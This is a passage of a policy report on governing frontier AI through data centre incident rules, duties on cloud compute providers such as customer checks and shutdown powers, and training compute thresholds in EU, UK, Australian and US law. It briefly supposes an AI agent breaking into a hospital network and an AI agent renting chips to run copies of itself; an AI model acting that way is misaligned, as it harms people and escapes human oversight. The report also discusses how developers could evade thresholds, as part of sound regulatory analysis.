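| EU: NIS2 directive | Generally medium-sized and large companies that sell data centre services | Early warning within 24 hours | Fuller notification within 72 hours; final report a month after that |
| Australia: Security of Critical Infrastructure Act 2018 | Commercial sites that mainly serve governments or other critical infrastructure | 12 hours if the incident significantly affects availability | 72 hours for incidents with a lesser impact |
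| UK: Cyber Security and Resilience Bill | Sites of 1 megawatt or more; 10 megawatts if the owner uses the site only for itself | Notification within 24 hours | Report within 72 hours |

All of these periods, except the one for the EU's final report, start when the company becomes aware of the incident. They are far shorter than the wait for energy figures, which can be more than a year.

NIS2, the EU's main cybersecurity directive, defines an incident as an event "compromising the availability, authenticity, integrity or confidentiality" of data or services (quoted in Springlex's *Article 8 Significant incidents with regard to data centre service providers*, 2024). Operators must report only significant incidents, which the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2024/2690* (2024) defines. For a data centre, Article 8 of the regulation lists a complete outage, a service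 limited for more than an hour, a suspected malicious act that compromises data, and a breach of physical access to the site.

Under general tests, data centre providers must also report a suspected malicious intrusion that could cause severe disruption, according to ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency. Smaller incidents count together if they share a cause, happen at least twice in six months and could cost the company more than €500,000 or 5 per cent of its annual turnover, as A&O Shearman's *EU digital providers under NIS2 get final implementing regulation on cybersecurity* explains. The directive's definition of a data centre service excludes buildings that a company runs only for itself, so a developer that trained its models in its own data centre would not have to report incidents under this heading.

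The Australian law is also narrower because it covers a commercial data centre only if the site mainly stores or processes data for governments, or important business data for other critical infrastructure such as banks and hospitals. A new site whose only tenant was a foreign AI lab might well fall outside it.

Britain has no minimum security rules for data centres yet. To show the need for them, ministers cite a heatwave in July 2022, when two data centres serving a hospital trust failed and took down most clinical computer systems at three hospitals. Clause 4 of the UK Parliament's *Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill* (2025) would make data centres an "essential service". Ofcom, the communications regulator, could then enter and inspect sites, interview staff and impose daily fines. Operators would also have to warn affected customers, according to Mondaq's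 *UK to update cyber security regime with Cyber Security and Resilience Bill*. The bill was not yet law on 16 November 2026, when *British government ‘complacent’ on cyber threats from hostile states, peers warn* (Martin, 2026) reported that a major vote was eight days away.

The British duty would include near misses, because it covers incidents that "could have had" a significant impact. Baroness Neville-Jones proposed removing those words, according to an amendment paper from the UK Parliament. They're worth keeping if the aim is to learn from failures, but they make the operator guess which of its many small faults might have become serious.

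All three laws are about computers that stop working or are broken into. Suppose an AI agent running on rented chips in a data centre breaks into a hospital's network in another city. The hospital has an incident to report. The data centre's operator has nothing to report under the EU's tests, because its site is running normally and is secure, and the tenant's data is intact. The British bill has a broader final category, for any other incident with a significant impact in the UK. A lawyer might stretch that category to cover this case, but the operator could not report an event it had no means of noticing.

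Some British politicians have tried to bring AI into these reports. In February 2026 the opposition's Ben Spencer moved an amendment requiring each report to state whether the incident involved a new kind of failure in a machine-learning system (TheyWorkForYou, *Clause 15*, 2026). On 19 October the government tabled its own amendment to help it learn how AI-related security incidents happen, and left the details to later regulations (Telecompaper, *UK govt moves to enhance protections against AI cyber threats*). Ministers were also considering powers to restrict access to AI systems that threaten national security (Howse, *UK providers face wider reporting under cyber bill*, 2026). Those powers would apply to the AI system, wherever it ran.

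### From megawatts to FLOP

A site's power supply limits how much arithmetic it can do, so one can estimate how long the site would need for a training run of a given size. The H100, an Nvidia chip that many developers have used for training, can perform about 10^15 operations per second. The estimate here assumes that each chip accounts for 1.4 kilowatts of the site's supply, with about half going to the chip itself and the rest to its share of the server, the network and the cooling. It also assumes that the chips average 40 per cent of their top speed.

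A 30-megawatt site can then power about 21,400 chips (30,000 kilowatts ÷ 1.4 kilowatts per chip). Together they perform 21,400 × 0.4 × 10^15 = 8.6 × 10^18 operations per second, so 10^26 operations take 11.7 million seconds, or 135 days. A 100-megawatt site has more than three times as many chips and needs about 41 days.

Newer chips shorten these times. Nvidia's GB200 NVL72, a rack of 72 chips, draws roughly 120 kilowatts and can perform about 1.8 × 10^17 operations per second at the same numerical precision. Each chip can therefore perform about 2.5 × 10^15 operations per second and draws about 1.67 kilowatts, or 2 kilowatts after adding a fifth for cooling and other overheads.

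| Site | H100: days to 10^25 | H100: days to 10^26 | GB200: days to 10^25 | GB200: days to 10^26 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 MW | 41 | 405 | 23 | 231 |
| 30 MW | 14 | 135 | 8 | 77 |
| 100 MW | 4 | 41 | 2 | 23 |

These results assume that the whole site works on one training run. They show that Australia's lower limit of 30 megawatts would be a poor boundary for frontier training. A 29-megawatt site full of the newer chips would be exempt from the data centre standards, yet it could pass California's threshold of 10^26 operations in 80 days. A 10-megawatt site could pass the EU's threshold of 10^25 operations in just over three weeks.

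The same number of megawatts can also represent different amounts of computing. Australia proposes to count a site's grid connection, while the EU counts the power demand of the installed computers and Britain counts the load that the site can support. If two sites each draw 30 megawatts from the grid, one with a PUE of 1.15 delivers 26 megawatts to its computers and one with a PUE of 1.90 delivers 16. With identical chips, the second site would take 65 per cent longer to complete the same training run. A fixed limit in megawatts also permits larger runs as chips improve. Britain plans to make its limits adjustable, partly for reasons like this.

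A threshold in megawatts works better for the very largest training runs. To perform 10^27 operations in a hundred days, a developer would need about 116,000 of the newer chips and about 230 megawatts. A site that size would be hard to hide from the grid company or passers-by. With fast enough links, though, the developer could split the run among eight exempt sites of 29 megawatts, each with a different owner.

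A megawatt threshold gives a regulator a list of places where someone could do a very large training run. To find out whether anyone is doing one, who it is and what the model can do, the regulator has to ask someone else or inspect the sites.

### Inference sites and shared sites

Many large data centres will never train a frontier model. The owner of the 30-megawatt site with H100s may want to use it only to answer users' queries. If each answer takes 10^15 operations, as in the earlier example, the site could produce about 8,600 answers a second at the same utilisation. The operator of such a site could fairly object to duties designed for training.

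The objection does not weaken the case for energy and water rules or the argument about theft. Running a model requires its weights, so an inference site holds a copy that is as valuable to a thief as the one at the training site. A site's use can also change. Many chips can handle both training and inference, and an operator that promised only inference in its planning application might rent the same halls to a developer for training two years later.

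The risk of theft, however, is a reason not to set the threshold in megawatts. A single GB200 rack has enough memory for the two-terabyte model described above, and it uses 0.4 per cent of the power of a 30-megawatt site. A small data centre with one such rack may need stronger security than a huge one that stores video files. It would make more sense to apply security duties wherever a developer keeps the weights of a frontier model, but the developer would then have to tell the regulator where they are.

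Shared sites raise a different difficulty, because an operator that leases out space may know nothing about its tenants' models. EU energy rules already allow for this lack of information. For the first two reporting periods, colocation operators that could not get full data on their tenants' servers could estimate the share of floor space their figures covered. They may also collect figures from tenants anonymously. If operators have trouble finding out how many servers are in their buildings, they cannot realistically be expected to assess what a model on those servers might do.

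Supporters of facility rules can reply that the operator should be responsible only for what it controls. It can secure the building, keep a list of its tenants and measure how much power each tenant uses. The power readings may help to distinguish training runs, which draw steady power, from inference, which draws more or less depending on the number of users. A law could also require the operator to add conditions to its leases, such as a duty on tenants to declare large training runs.

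This is a good answer for security and record-keeping, but for anything that concerns the model, the operator would only be passing on what the tenant had told it. A steady load does not prove that a tenant is training a model, let alone a dangerous one, and a tenant can disguise training by running other jobs on the same chips. In many buildings the tenant is a cloud company that rents its chips to others, so even an honest declaration might give the operator only the cloud company's name, not the developer's.

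## The case for duties on providers of computing power

A cloud company, unlike the data centre's operator, knows which developers rent its chips, bills them and can switch the chips off. Heim and colleagues therefore want compute providers to act as regulatory intermediaries, private firms that check their customers on the state's behalf. Airlines do this when they check passengers' identities and refuse boarding, as do banks when they report suspicious payments.

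The proposal addresses a weakness in laws that rely on developers to report their own training runs. A developer has reasons to understate the size of a run that would bring it more duties, and a regulator with no other source of information may never find out. The regulator could check the developer's report against the provider's records. It would also have few firms to supervise, because only a small number can supply tens of thousands of linked AI chips, and each typically serves several developers.

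### Securer, record keeper, verifier, enforcer

Heim and colleagues describe four roles for providers and assess how well a provider could perform each with the technology of 2024.

| Role | What the provider would do | How far it could do this in 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Securer | Protect weights, algorithms and training data from theft | Well enough against opportunistic thieves, but not against state-backed hackers |
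| Record keeper | Keep data on who used which chips, and for how long | Almost fully, since providers already keep such records |
| Verifier | Check who the customer is and whether its account of its work is true | For identity, the type of a large job and the amount of compute, but not for code or data |
| Enforcer | Limit or end service to a customer that breaks the rules | By closing an account, but not by blocking one particular model |

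Records are most useful after something has gone wrong. If an AI system causes harm and its developer kept poor records, investigators could still use the computing provider's records to find out who ran the system and when. The provider could keep the details itself and release them in response to a warrant, while giving the government only anonymous totals.

Verification takes more work. Suppose a law requires developers to notify the government before they start a very large training run. A customer rents enough chips for such a run but tells the provider that it will train several small models. The provider could check this statement against how the customer uses the chips and report any mismatch to the regulator. Alternatively, it could refuse access to the chips until the customer proves that it has notified the government.

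The strongest reason to give providers legal duties is that they can stop a training run halfway, whereas a regulator can usually fine a developer only after it has broken the rules. Instead of cutting the customer off, a provider could slow the job down or reduce the number of chips while the regulator investigates, much as a bank holds a doubtful payment. Because a mistaken shutdown could be very expensive for the developer, Heim and colleagues want formal rules on when a provider may act and a way for the customer to appeal.

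### From the invoice to the training run

A provider's first evidence of a customer's plans is the order, which specifies the type and number of chips and the network between them. A customer that orders 20,000 AI chips with very fast links is more likely than most to be planning a large training run. The order alone doesn't prove this, since scientists also use such chips for simulations.

The bill then shows how long the customer used the chips. Providers charge by the chip-hour (one chip used for one hour) and can convert chip-hours into a maximum number of operations. At top speed, an H100 performs about 3.6 × 10^18 operations per hour, so 10^26 operations take at least 28 million chip-hours. A customer with 20,000 H100s would use that many in 58 days. Until then, the provider can be sure that the customer has not completed a run of 10^26 operations on its chips, but afterwards it can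 tell from the bill only that such a run was possible.

The provider can narrow the estimate by reading the chips' built-in counters, which record how hard the chips are working. If the chips average 40 per cent of their top speed, the customer will have performed only 4 × 10^25 operations by day 58 and will not reach 10^26 until day 145. A provider without access to the counters can use power consumption as a rougher guide. A busy chip draws far more electricity than an idle one, although power does not rise in exact proportion to the work done.

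The provider still has to work out what kind of job is running. Software can learn to recognise jobs from their power use, memory activity and network traffic. In one test that Heim and colleagues cite, such software was 95 per cent accurate at distinguishing AI jobs across ten types of model. They warn that the researchers mostly ran the jobs themselves, on few kinds of hardware, and that even a 5 per cent error rate may be too high.

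For example, a provider might have 1,000 large jobs, of which ten are frontier training runs, and software that misclassifies 5 per cent of each kind. The software would flag nine or ten of the frontier runs and about 50 other jobs, so roughly five out of six reports to the regulator would be false. The provider could reduce the number of false reports by asking customers to declare what they are doing and following up on doubtful cases. Heim and colleagues recommend combining these methods.

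Without reading the customer's code or data, a provider cannot tell whether the training data contain dangerous biological information, whether the developer ran a required safety test, or which finished model a customer is running.

"Confidential computing" might eventually fill some of these gaps. It uses a sealed area on some chips to keep code and data secret even from the provider. In principle, a customer could use it to prove one fact, such as having run a particular test, without revealing anything else. Developers and providers had not shown by 2024 that this worked for large commercial jobs.

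### Know-your-customer checks

Banks must establish who their customers are and who ultimately owns them. Egan and Heim (2023) proposed a similar duty for US compute providers in *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers*. It would apply only to customers who used about as much compute as it took to train the leading models of the time, such as GPT-4. The government would review the threshold regularly, lowering it if developers learned to train equally capable models with less compute, and raising it if society became better at managing the risks.

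A provider would add up each customer's chip-hours and start its checks before the customer reached the threshold. In the example above, a provider that set a warning at 80 per cent of 10^26 operations would contact the customer on day 46. It would then:

- obtain the company's registration documents and the names of its directors
- identify everyone who controls the company or owns at least 25 per cent of it
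- check these details against government registers
- ask what the compute is for and whether the customer will sublet any of it
- watch for changes, such as a customer that said it would only run models but appears to be training one

Under Egan and Heim's proposal, a provider would report a customer to the government if the customer matched a "high-risk" profile. Warning signs could include unclear funding, strong links to a country of concern or a request for far more compute than leading models normally need. They also want providers to confirm that each customer is a genuine legal entity, in case an AI agent tries to rent chips to run copies of itself.

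These checks would let a regulator identify who was working at the frontier, but they would not make any model safer unless the law attached conditions to the compute. Egan and Heim suggest that, if safety and cybersecurity rules become compulsory, providers could ask customers to confirm that they follow them. The provider would then control access to the chips, while the developer remained responsible for how it trained the model.

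The experience of American banks suggests that reporting rules need enforcement. Regulators did little to enforce the reporting rules of the Bank Secrecy Act from 1972 to 1985, and few banks complied. A $500,000 penalty against the Bank of Boston in 1985 led to a sharp rise in reports, but also to more evasion by customers. Compliance with financial crime rules cost American institutions an estimated $40.7 billion in 2022. Egan and Heim expect a similar scheme for compute providers to be much cheaper because it would initially affect only a handful of models, although they concede that more customers would reach the threshold as training runs grew.

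### What became of the American rules

The United States came close to creating several of these duties. President Biden's Executive Order 14110 of October 2023 told companies to report large computing clusters to the government, including their location and total computing power. According to DatacenterDynamics' *Biden AI executive order says companies will have to report large compute*, the duty covered a cluster in a single data centre that had network links faster than 100 gigabits per second and could theoretically perform up to 10^20 operations per second. Owners had to report such clusters whether they rented out the chips or used them themselves.

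A cluster of that size would need about 100,000 H100s. At 40 per cent of top speed, it could complete a run of 10^26 operations in 29 days. The 20,000 chips in the earlier example could complete the same run in 145 days, but their owner would not have had to report them. As Heim and colleagues acknowledge, the threshold was too high to cover every cluster capable of training a frontier model. DatacenterDynamics pointed out that the order did not specify a numerical precision. Chips work faster with less precise numbers, so the same cluster could be above or below the threshold depending on which precision its owner used to calculate its speed.

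The order directed the Department of Commerce to write rules on foreign customers for US cloud companies and the foreign firms that resell their services. Under the text in the Federal Register (2023), resellers would have to record details about a foreign customer, including its name and address, its means of payment and the internet addresses from which it used the account. In January 2024 the department proposed a rule that would require cloud companies to verify the identities of all foreign customers, however little compute they used, and to report their training runs above 10^26 operations. A government advisory committee on telecommunications had already criticised checks this broad as ineffective against cyber threats and bad for privacy and competitiveness. Heim and colleagues would check only customers working at the frontier, whether foreign or American.

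In September 2024 the department proposed a second rule that would require companies to report every quarter on their large training runs and clusters. Neither rule was final when Donald Trump returned to office in January 2025.

Trump revoked Biden's Executive Order 14110 on 20 January 2025 through Executive Order 14148, which lists it in section 2(ggg), as printed in the Federal Register's *Initial Rescissions of Harmful Executive Orders and Actions* (2025). His letter to Congress of 17 March, reproduced in the White House's *Initial Rescissions of Harmful Executive Orders and Actions* (2025), confirms this. Some secondary sources, including OECD (2026) and Ansari's *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026), wrongly attribute the revocation to Executive Order 14179, which came three days later. The excerpt from that order in the Benton Institute's *Removing Barriers to American Leadership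 in Artificial Intelligence* calls Biden's order "revoked" and directs officials to review everything the government had done under it.

The revocation removed the order behind the cluster reports and both proposed rules, but it left some of the legal basis for checking foreign customers. Trump wrote in his letter that the national emergency over malicious cyber activity, declared in 2015, remains in effect. His Executive Order 13984 of January 2021, which had already called for identity checks on foreign cloud customers, is not on the list of revoked orders. A president could therefore return to such checks without a new law from Congress.

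The customer rule for cloud companies under Executive Order 14110 never got past the proposal stage, so Ansari overstates the case in arguing that the order showed their reporting was workable in practice. The order showed that officials could write such a duty, but not that providers could report accurately or customers would be honest.

California's SB 1047 would have gone further. The final text of the bill covered anyone who operated a cluster of at least 10^20 operations per second, with the same network speed as in Biden's order. If a customer used enough compute to train a model covered by the bill, the operator had to:

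- record the customer's identity, contact details, means of payment and business purpose
- assess whether the customer intended to train such a model
- keep records for seven years and give them to the state's attorney general on request
- be able to shut down promptly any resources the customer was using to train or run models

These duties would have applied to both American and foreign customers, and would have made operators record keepers, verifiers and, to some extent, enforcers. The governor vetoed the bill in September 2024. In his veto message, he objected mainly to regulating only the largest and most expensive models.

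SB 53, which California passed a year later, places no duties on cluster operators, and its text includes no explanation for this. One possible reason is that the law relies mainly on companies disclosing how they manage the risks of their own models, and a cloud company could not make those disclosures for its customers. None of the six duties that Australia announced in November 2026 applies to cloud companies as such.

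### Customer confidentiality

Cloud companies offer their customers privacy, and those customers include competing AI developers. If a provider had to inspect code or training data, developers might move to another country or build their own data centres. Governments could also misuse the provider's access. Heim and colleagues note that Chinese law requires companies to assist the country's intelligence services when told to, and that in 2022 the US government used its surveillance powers to order Microsoft to give it access to at least 42,000 accounts.

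Supporters of these duties reply that a provider can check a customer's identity and how much computing power it uses without looking at its code or data, because the provider already has this information for billing and maintenance. The checks would cover a few large companies, whereas privacy laws such as the EU's General Data Protection Regulation mainly protect individuals. Reporting could also be limited to cases where the provider has reasonable grounds to suspect a violation.

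This reply is convincing for identity and chip-hours but weaker for the purpose of a job. Egan and Heim admit that a provider would struggle to verify a customer's stated purpose, since both training and inference can use a lot of compute. Detailed measurements of how the chips behave might also reveal something about the customer's work, so the provider would have to limit who could see them and how long it kept them.

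### Developers that own their chips

The comparison with banks does not hold when the provider is also the customer. Under this scheme, Google and Meta, for example, would be checking themselves. A close partnership can create a similar problem. Microsoft had invested in OpenAI, and Amazon in Anthropic, so each provider stood to gain from its customer's progress. Heim and colleagues warn of "unusually strong incentives to collude on false reporting" in such cases.

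They propose extra supervision, including inspections by the regulator, protection for whistleblowers and perhaps licences for providers. Governments could also keep a register of sales and transfers of advanced chips. If a company reported a cluster of 20,000 chips but the register showed that it had bought 60,000, the regulator would know to ask about the other 40,000.

These measures could work, but they lose much of the advantage of regulating providers. The regulator would no longer have an independent firm to check the developer's account and would have to inspect the developer directly, so the duty would in effect fall on the developer. The chip register is an exception, because the seller can supply the information.

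### Work divided among providers

A customer can try to stay below a threshold by using several providers. When American banks had to report cash transactions above $10,000 in a day, some customers similarly split their money between days or accounts. The United States later made this practice, known as structuring, a crime.

Heim and colleagues argue that structuring is harder with compute because each new generation of models usually needs about ten times as much as the last. If the threshold is just above what current models use, a developer training a next-generation model would need more than ten providers to stay below the threshold at each one. It would have to find that many with enough suitable chips and make them work together, which would slow training.

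The argument depends on the size of the run. A developer that wanted to perform 2 × 10^26 operations could stay below 10^26 at each provider by using only three. It could use them one after another, moving the partly trained model each time, so the providers would not have to work together. To catch this, Heim and colleagues suggest monitoring the rate of computation as well as the total. Each provider would then see that the customer was computing at the pace of a frontier training run, even if the customer left after a few weeks.

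Providers could also compare customer lists, but American antitrust law may restrict what competitors can tell each other. Egan and Heim want the government to publish guidance on what is allowed. Providers could instead send their figures to a regulator, which would add them up, but the regulator would have to receive reports even on customers who were below the threshold at every provider.

### Legal limits

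Biden's order relied on two laws, and both had gaps. The Defense Production Act let the government demand information from companies about the country's industrial capacity, but it did not provide for continuous checks. The International Emergency Economic Powers Act let it restrict dealings with foreigners, but only during a declared national emergency. Neither gave the government clear authority to make a cloud company stop an American customer's training run. Even for foreign customers, the proposed rules allowed a cut-off only in response to malicious cyber activity, not because a model in training might become dangerous. Heim and colleagues conclude that a complete scheme would probably need new legislation.

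A new law would settle the question of authority at home but not the conflicts with other countries' laws. The EU's highest court has struck down two agreements on sending personal data to the United States because they did not protect Europeans' privacy well enough. If American providers had to report on European customers to the US government, they could face similar challenges. Heim and colleagues suggest that a provider could instead report to the government of an allied country where its customer is based, and the two governments could then share the information they needed.

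Compliance costs could also favour the largest cloud companies, which already dominate the market. A small provider might turn away frontier customers rather than build a system to check them. Heim and colleagues think public standards and free software could reduce this problem. A threshold high enough to exempt small providers, however, would let developers avoid the checks by using those providers.

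### Verification built into the chips

In principle, a chip could keep a secure count of its own operations, so a regulator would not have to trust either the developer or the provider. Ansari's study of April 2026 assessed 20 ways of using hardware to monitor, verify or enforce rules on AI. It rated the use of providers' billing records as possible now and customer checks as possible in the near term, but found that secure counting on the chip still needed research and development. It cites one estimate that such features would take 18 months to four years to develop, and that it would take another four years for enough of the new chips to come into use.

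An international treaty would most need the least mature methods, because a government can fine a domestic cloud company for false records but cannot fine a rival state. Ansari thinks it would be enough for inspectors to be able to see that someone had tampered with a chip, as they can with the seals used in nuclear inspections, even if the chips were not tamper-proof. Governments may not have long to arrange this, because it is easier while a few companies make nearly all advanced chips, and Ansari expects that period to end.

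A law passed in 2027 would therefore have to rely mainly on providers' records and inspections. Secure chips could strengthen it later, but even a perfect count of operations would not show whether a model is dangerous, and better algorithms may let developers build an equally capable model with fewer operations.

*Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026), a companion study, considered whether providers could also help to regulate inference. The same companies often supply the chips for it, so they could keep records and check customers. But a training run is one long job for one large customer, whereas inference can involve many small requests, often sent by software. Monitoring each request would also intrude much more on users' privacy. Of the study's 20 methods, 15 use technology that companies already sell, but none was adequate against a powerful state that ran the model itself. Providers can't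 help when people run published models on their own computers.

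## The case for duties triggered by large training runs

A cloud company can only estimate the size of a customer's training run, but the customer has planned the run and knows roughly how much computation it will take. A law can therefore place duties on anyone who carries out a run above a certain size. The EU's AI Act applies extra rules above 10^25 FLOP, and California's SB 53 applies above 10^26. Lennart Heim and Leonie Koessler defend such thresholds in *Training Compute Thresholds* and note that an early draft of a Chinese AI law also used training compute as one of its criteria.

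Governments often learn what a model can do only after the developer has trained or even released it, as Belfield (2024) explains in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*. By then someone may have stolen the model or used it to do harm. Regulating models according to their abilities would be more direct, but it could come too late. Belfield proposes that developers notify the government before they start a very large training run. If the risks grew, developers would have to submit a risk assessment beforehand, and eventually get approval, as companies already do for rocket launches.

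### Why compute is a useful trigger

Research on scaling laws has found that using more compute to train a model predictably lowers its "loss", which measures how badly it predicts data such as the next word in a text. Models with lower loss tend to do better at practical tasks. GPT-4 took about 2 × 10^25 FLOP to train, 10,000 times as much as GPT-2. So if a developer plans a run much larger than any before it, a regulator has reason to expect new capabilities, even if nobody can predict which ones.

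The link from compute to risk is less direct. Heim and Koessler describe how compute correlates with loss, loss with capabilities, and capabilities with risk. None of these correlations is perfect. Larger models have done worse than smaller ones at some tasks, and some abilities seem to appear suddenly while loss falls smoothly. The risk also depends on how many people want to misuse a model and how well society can defend itself. Heim and Koessler therefore call training compute a "very crude proxy" for risk, but still prefer it to the alternatives for choosing which models to examine.

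One reason to tie duties to large training runs is that the regulator can require precautions from the first day of training. The developer has to estimate the compute in advance to plan its budget, and reporting this estimate takes little extra work. Early precautions are especially useful for security, because a partly trained model may already be worth stealing.

Compute is also fairly hard to manipulate. A developer could avoid a rule based on test scores by training its model to do badly on the test. If it cuts training compute to stay under a compute threshold, without improving its methods, it gets a weaker model that is also likely to be less dangerous.

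The threshold spares most small developers because large runs are expensive. Heim and Koessler estimate that renting the chips for a run of 10^25 FLOP costs about $7 million, and for 10^26 FLOP about $70 million. They assume an H100 rents for $1.80 per hour, which they admit is optimistic. If the chips average 40 per cent of their top speed, as in the earlier examples, the costs at that price rise to $12.5 million and $125 million. These figures exclude staff and experiments. Belfield thinks regulators could focus on the five to ten largest companies, each of which would do a frontier run only once or twice a year.

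This advantage shrinks if the threshold stays the same. The amount of computation a dollar buys has doubled about every two years. If that trend continues, a training run that cost $7 million in 2024 would cost less than $2 million by the end of 2028.

### Calculating the size of a run

A developer can estimate training compute (C) with the formula C = 6 × N × D, where N is the number of parameters the model uses for each token (a word or part of a word) and D is the number of tokens in the training data. The 6 is the approximate number of operations per parameter for each token. Processing the token takes about two, a multiplication and an addition, and working out how to correct the parameters takes about four more.

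Meta trained Llama 3.1 405B, which has 405 billion parameters, on about 15.6 trillion tokens. The formula gives 6 × (4.05 × 10^11) × (1.56 × 10^13) = 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP. This is almost four times the EU threshold but 38 per cent of California's. Meta would have needed about 41 trillion tokens to reach 10^26 FLOP with a model of the same size.

This example comes from a 2025 report, also called *Training Compute Thresholds*, that Erben, Negele, Heim and Sevilla wrote for the Joint Research Centre, the European Commission's scientific service. Heim worked on both publications, so they are not independent of each other. A more detailed calculation, which includes the extra computation needed for long texts, gives 4.06 × 10^25 FLOP, so the short formula is accurate enough here.

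The number of chips provides a check. Meta used 16,384 H100s, which at 40 per cent of top speed would perform 6.6 × 10^18 operations per second and finish the run in 67 days. That is plausible, since Erben and colleagues say leading models usually take two to four months to train.

In a "mixture-of-experts" model, each token passes through only some parts of the model, so N can be much smaller than the total number of parameters. A model with a trillion parameters that uses 50 billion of them for each token would take 6 × 10^24 FLOP to train on 20 trillion tokens. That is below the EU threshold, even though the model is more than twice the size of Llama 3.1 405B.

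Deciding which computation to include is harder. Heim and Koessler would count only pre-training, because the scaling laws are based on it and because developers may fine-tune one model many times. Recital 111 of the AI Act, which helps to interpret the law, counts all activities intended to improve the model before deployment, including fine-tuning and generating synthetic data (training material produced by other models).

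Erben and colleagues would include any computation that changes the final model's parameters or produces material useful only for training that model. They would leave out abandoned experiments and synthetic data that other developers could reuse, although they acknowledge that the recital mentions synthetic data.

The measured size of a training run can depend heavily on whether the total includes computation used to generate training data. AlphaGo Zero, a 2017 program that learned the board game Go by playing against itself, used about 5.4 × 10^13 FLOP to choose each move and only about 10^11 to learn from it. Counting the learning alone would leave out more than 99 per cent of the computation. Developers now use similar methods for language models, which may produce many attempts at a problem before learning from the successful ones.

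### How the EU classifies a model

The AI Act's rules on general-purpose models apply only to models that can do a wide range of tasks. Under the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025), a model normally qualifies if its training took more than 10^23 FLOP and it can generate language, or images or video from text. Training a model with a billion parameters on a large dataset typically takes about this much compute. But a model trained with 10^24 FLOP that can only transcribe speech does not qualify, because its abilities are too narrow. The guidelines are not binding, but the Commission uses them when it enforces the Act.

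The EU AI Act places extra duties on providers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk", including evaluating the model and reporting serious incidents. The European Commission's *General FAQ* explains that the main test is whether a model's capabilities match or exceed those of the most advanced models. The Act presumes that a model meets this test if its training took more than 10^25 FLOP.

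The developer must notify the Commission as soon as the model passes the threshold or the developer knows that it will, and no more than two weeks later. In the notification, the developer can argue that the model is less capable than the most advanced ones or, for some other reason, does not pose systemic risk. If the Commission agrees, the extra duties end when it tells the developer. If the Commission disagrees, the duties apply from the moment the model passed the threshold, so the developer cannot postpone them by contesting the classification.

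Because the test compares a model with the most advanced ones, a developer's argument may become stronger as the leading models improve. A new model trained with 1.2 × 10^25 FLOP could be far behind them, but its developer would still have to notify the Commission, which would have to consider the developer's arguments.

The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold as posing systemic risk if its capabilities or impact are equivalent to those of the most advanced models. It can do this on its own initiative or after an alert from a panel of scientists. This brings in some models that the threshold wrongly leaves out, but only if somebody notices them, because a developer has no duty to notify the Commission of a run of 8 × 10^24 FLOP.

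These duties apply to companies that place a model on the EU market, for example by offering it through a cloud service. Using a model internally can also count as placing it on the market if the model is essential to a service the company sells. SB 53 applies earlier, from the start of a large enough training run.

A company that modifies someone else's model may count as the provider of a new model if it significantly changes the original's generality, capabilities or systemic risk, according to Technology's Legal Edge's *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025). The Commission generally presumes this if the modification uses more than a third as much compute as training the original did. If the original's training compute can't be determined, other thresholds apply, according to PPC Land's *Commission releases AI Act guidelines and Meta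 won't sign code of practice*. artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of Guidelines for GPAI Models* gives these as a third of 10^25 FLOP for modifying a model with systemic risk and a third of 10^23 FLOP for other general-purpose models.

The one-third rule protects the many companies that make small changes, but it can produce odd results. A third of Llama 3.1 405B's training compute is about 1.27 × 10^25 FLOP. A company that modified the model using 1.2 × 10^25 FLOP would fall below this limit, even though a new model trained with that much compute would pass the systemic-risk threshold. If Llama's training compute were unknown, the limit would be only 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP, and the same modification would exceed it.

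### When a developer knows, and how to check

The two-week deadline depends on when a developer "knows" that its model will pass the threshold. Erben and colleagues divide the work into stages but warn that the timing varies between companies.

| Stage | Usual timing | What the developer knows |
|---|---|---|
| Planning the infrastructure | 3 to 12 months before training | Approximate size of the model and maximum compute available |
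| Designing the model | 1 to 3 months before | Rough number of parameters and amount of data |
| Small-scale experiments | 2 to 6 weeks before | A tested design and a better estimate of compute |
| Committing the chips | Days to 2 weeks before | Final settings and a reliable estimate |
| Starting the run | Day 0 | How fast the chips are really working |
| Finishing the run | Usually 2 to 6 months later | The final amount of compute |

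They would require notification when the developer commits the chips, since the estimate is then reliable and most of the money is still unspent. In their summary, they say developers have a reliable estimate one to three weeks before training, slightly earlier than in the table. Elsewhere they suggest that developers notify three to four weeks ahead.

These differences matter because the notice period is short. If a developer becomes certain ten days before the run and takes the full two weeks to notify the Commission, the notification arrives four days after training has begun. That is early enough for a regulator that wants to know who is training large models, but too late for one that wants to read a risk assessment before training starts. Requiring approval before training would need an earlier deadline, so the developer would have to work from a less certain estimate.

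An early notification also contains little information about risk, because there is no model to test yet. Erben and colleagues suggest that developers send more details after training and again when the model is final. This schedule still assumes that a run has a clear beginning and end. If a developer keeps updating the same model, Erben and colleagues would require notification when the developer commits to a plan that will take the model past the threshold.

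To check the figures, Erben and colleagues would require developers to calculate training compute twice, once from the parameters and data and once from the chips and time. In a comparison of 23 models, the two methods' results differed by a factor of 1.4 on average. They recommend using the geometric mean of the two results, which is the square root of their product. If one method gives 8 × 10^24 FLOP and the other 1.4 × 10^25, the geometric mean is about 1.06 × 10^25, just above the EU threshold.

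This helps catch mistakes, but the developer supplies both sets of figures and could falsify them consistently. Honest estimates can also differ by a factor of two, so a regulator that estimated 1.8 × 10^25 for a run declared at 9 × 10^24 could not be sure that the developer had lied.

The regulator could look for other evidence, such as electricity use, the cloud records described earlier or reports from employees. EU law already protects whistleblowers who report breaches of the AI Act. But about 75 per cent of data centres are outside Europe, which makes it harder for the Commission to obtain cloud records.

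Erben and colleagues also suggest comparing a model's test results with its declared compute. An unusually good result could mean that the developer had understated the size of the run or had found a more efficient method, so the regulator would have to investigate.

### Why compute is becoming a weaker guide

Heim and Koessler left out fine-tuning in 2024, partly because it used so little compute. It usually took about 1 per cent as much as pre-training, and 14 per cent in the largest case they knew of, apart from one small robotics model. DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, then used about 20 per cent of its compute for the R1 model on post-training to improve the model's reasoning. Erben and colleagues say they probably would not have predicted this a year earlier.

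Such techniques can improve a model much more than expected from the compute they use. Heim and Koessler cite evidence that improvements after pre-training can be equivalent to a five- to twentyfold increase in training compute. With a fivefold gain, a model trained with 8 × 10^24 FLOP could perform like one trained with 4 × 10^25, but the EU would presume systemic risk only for the second.

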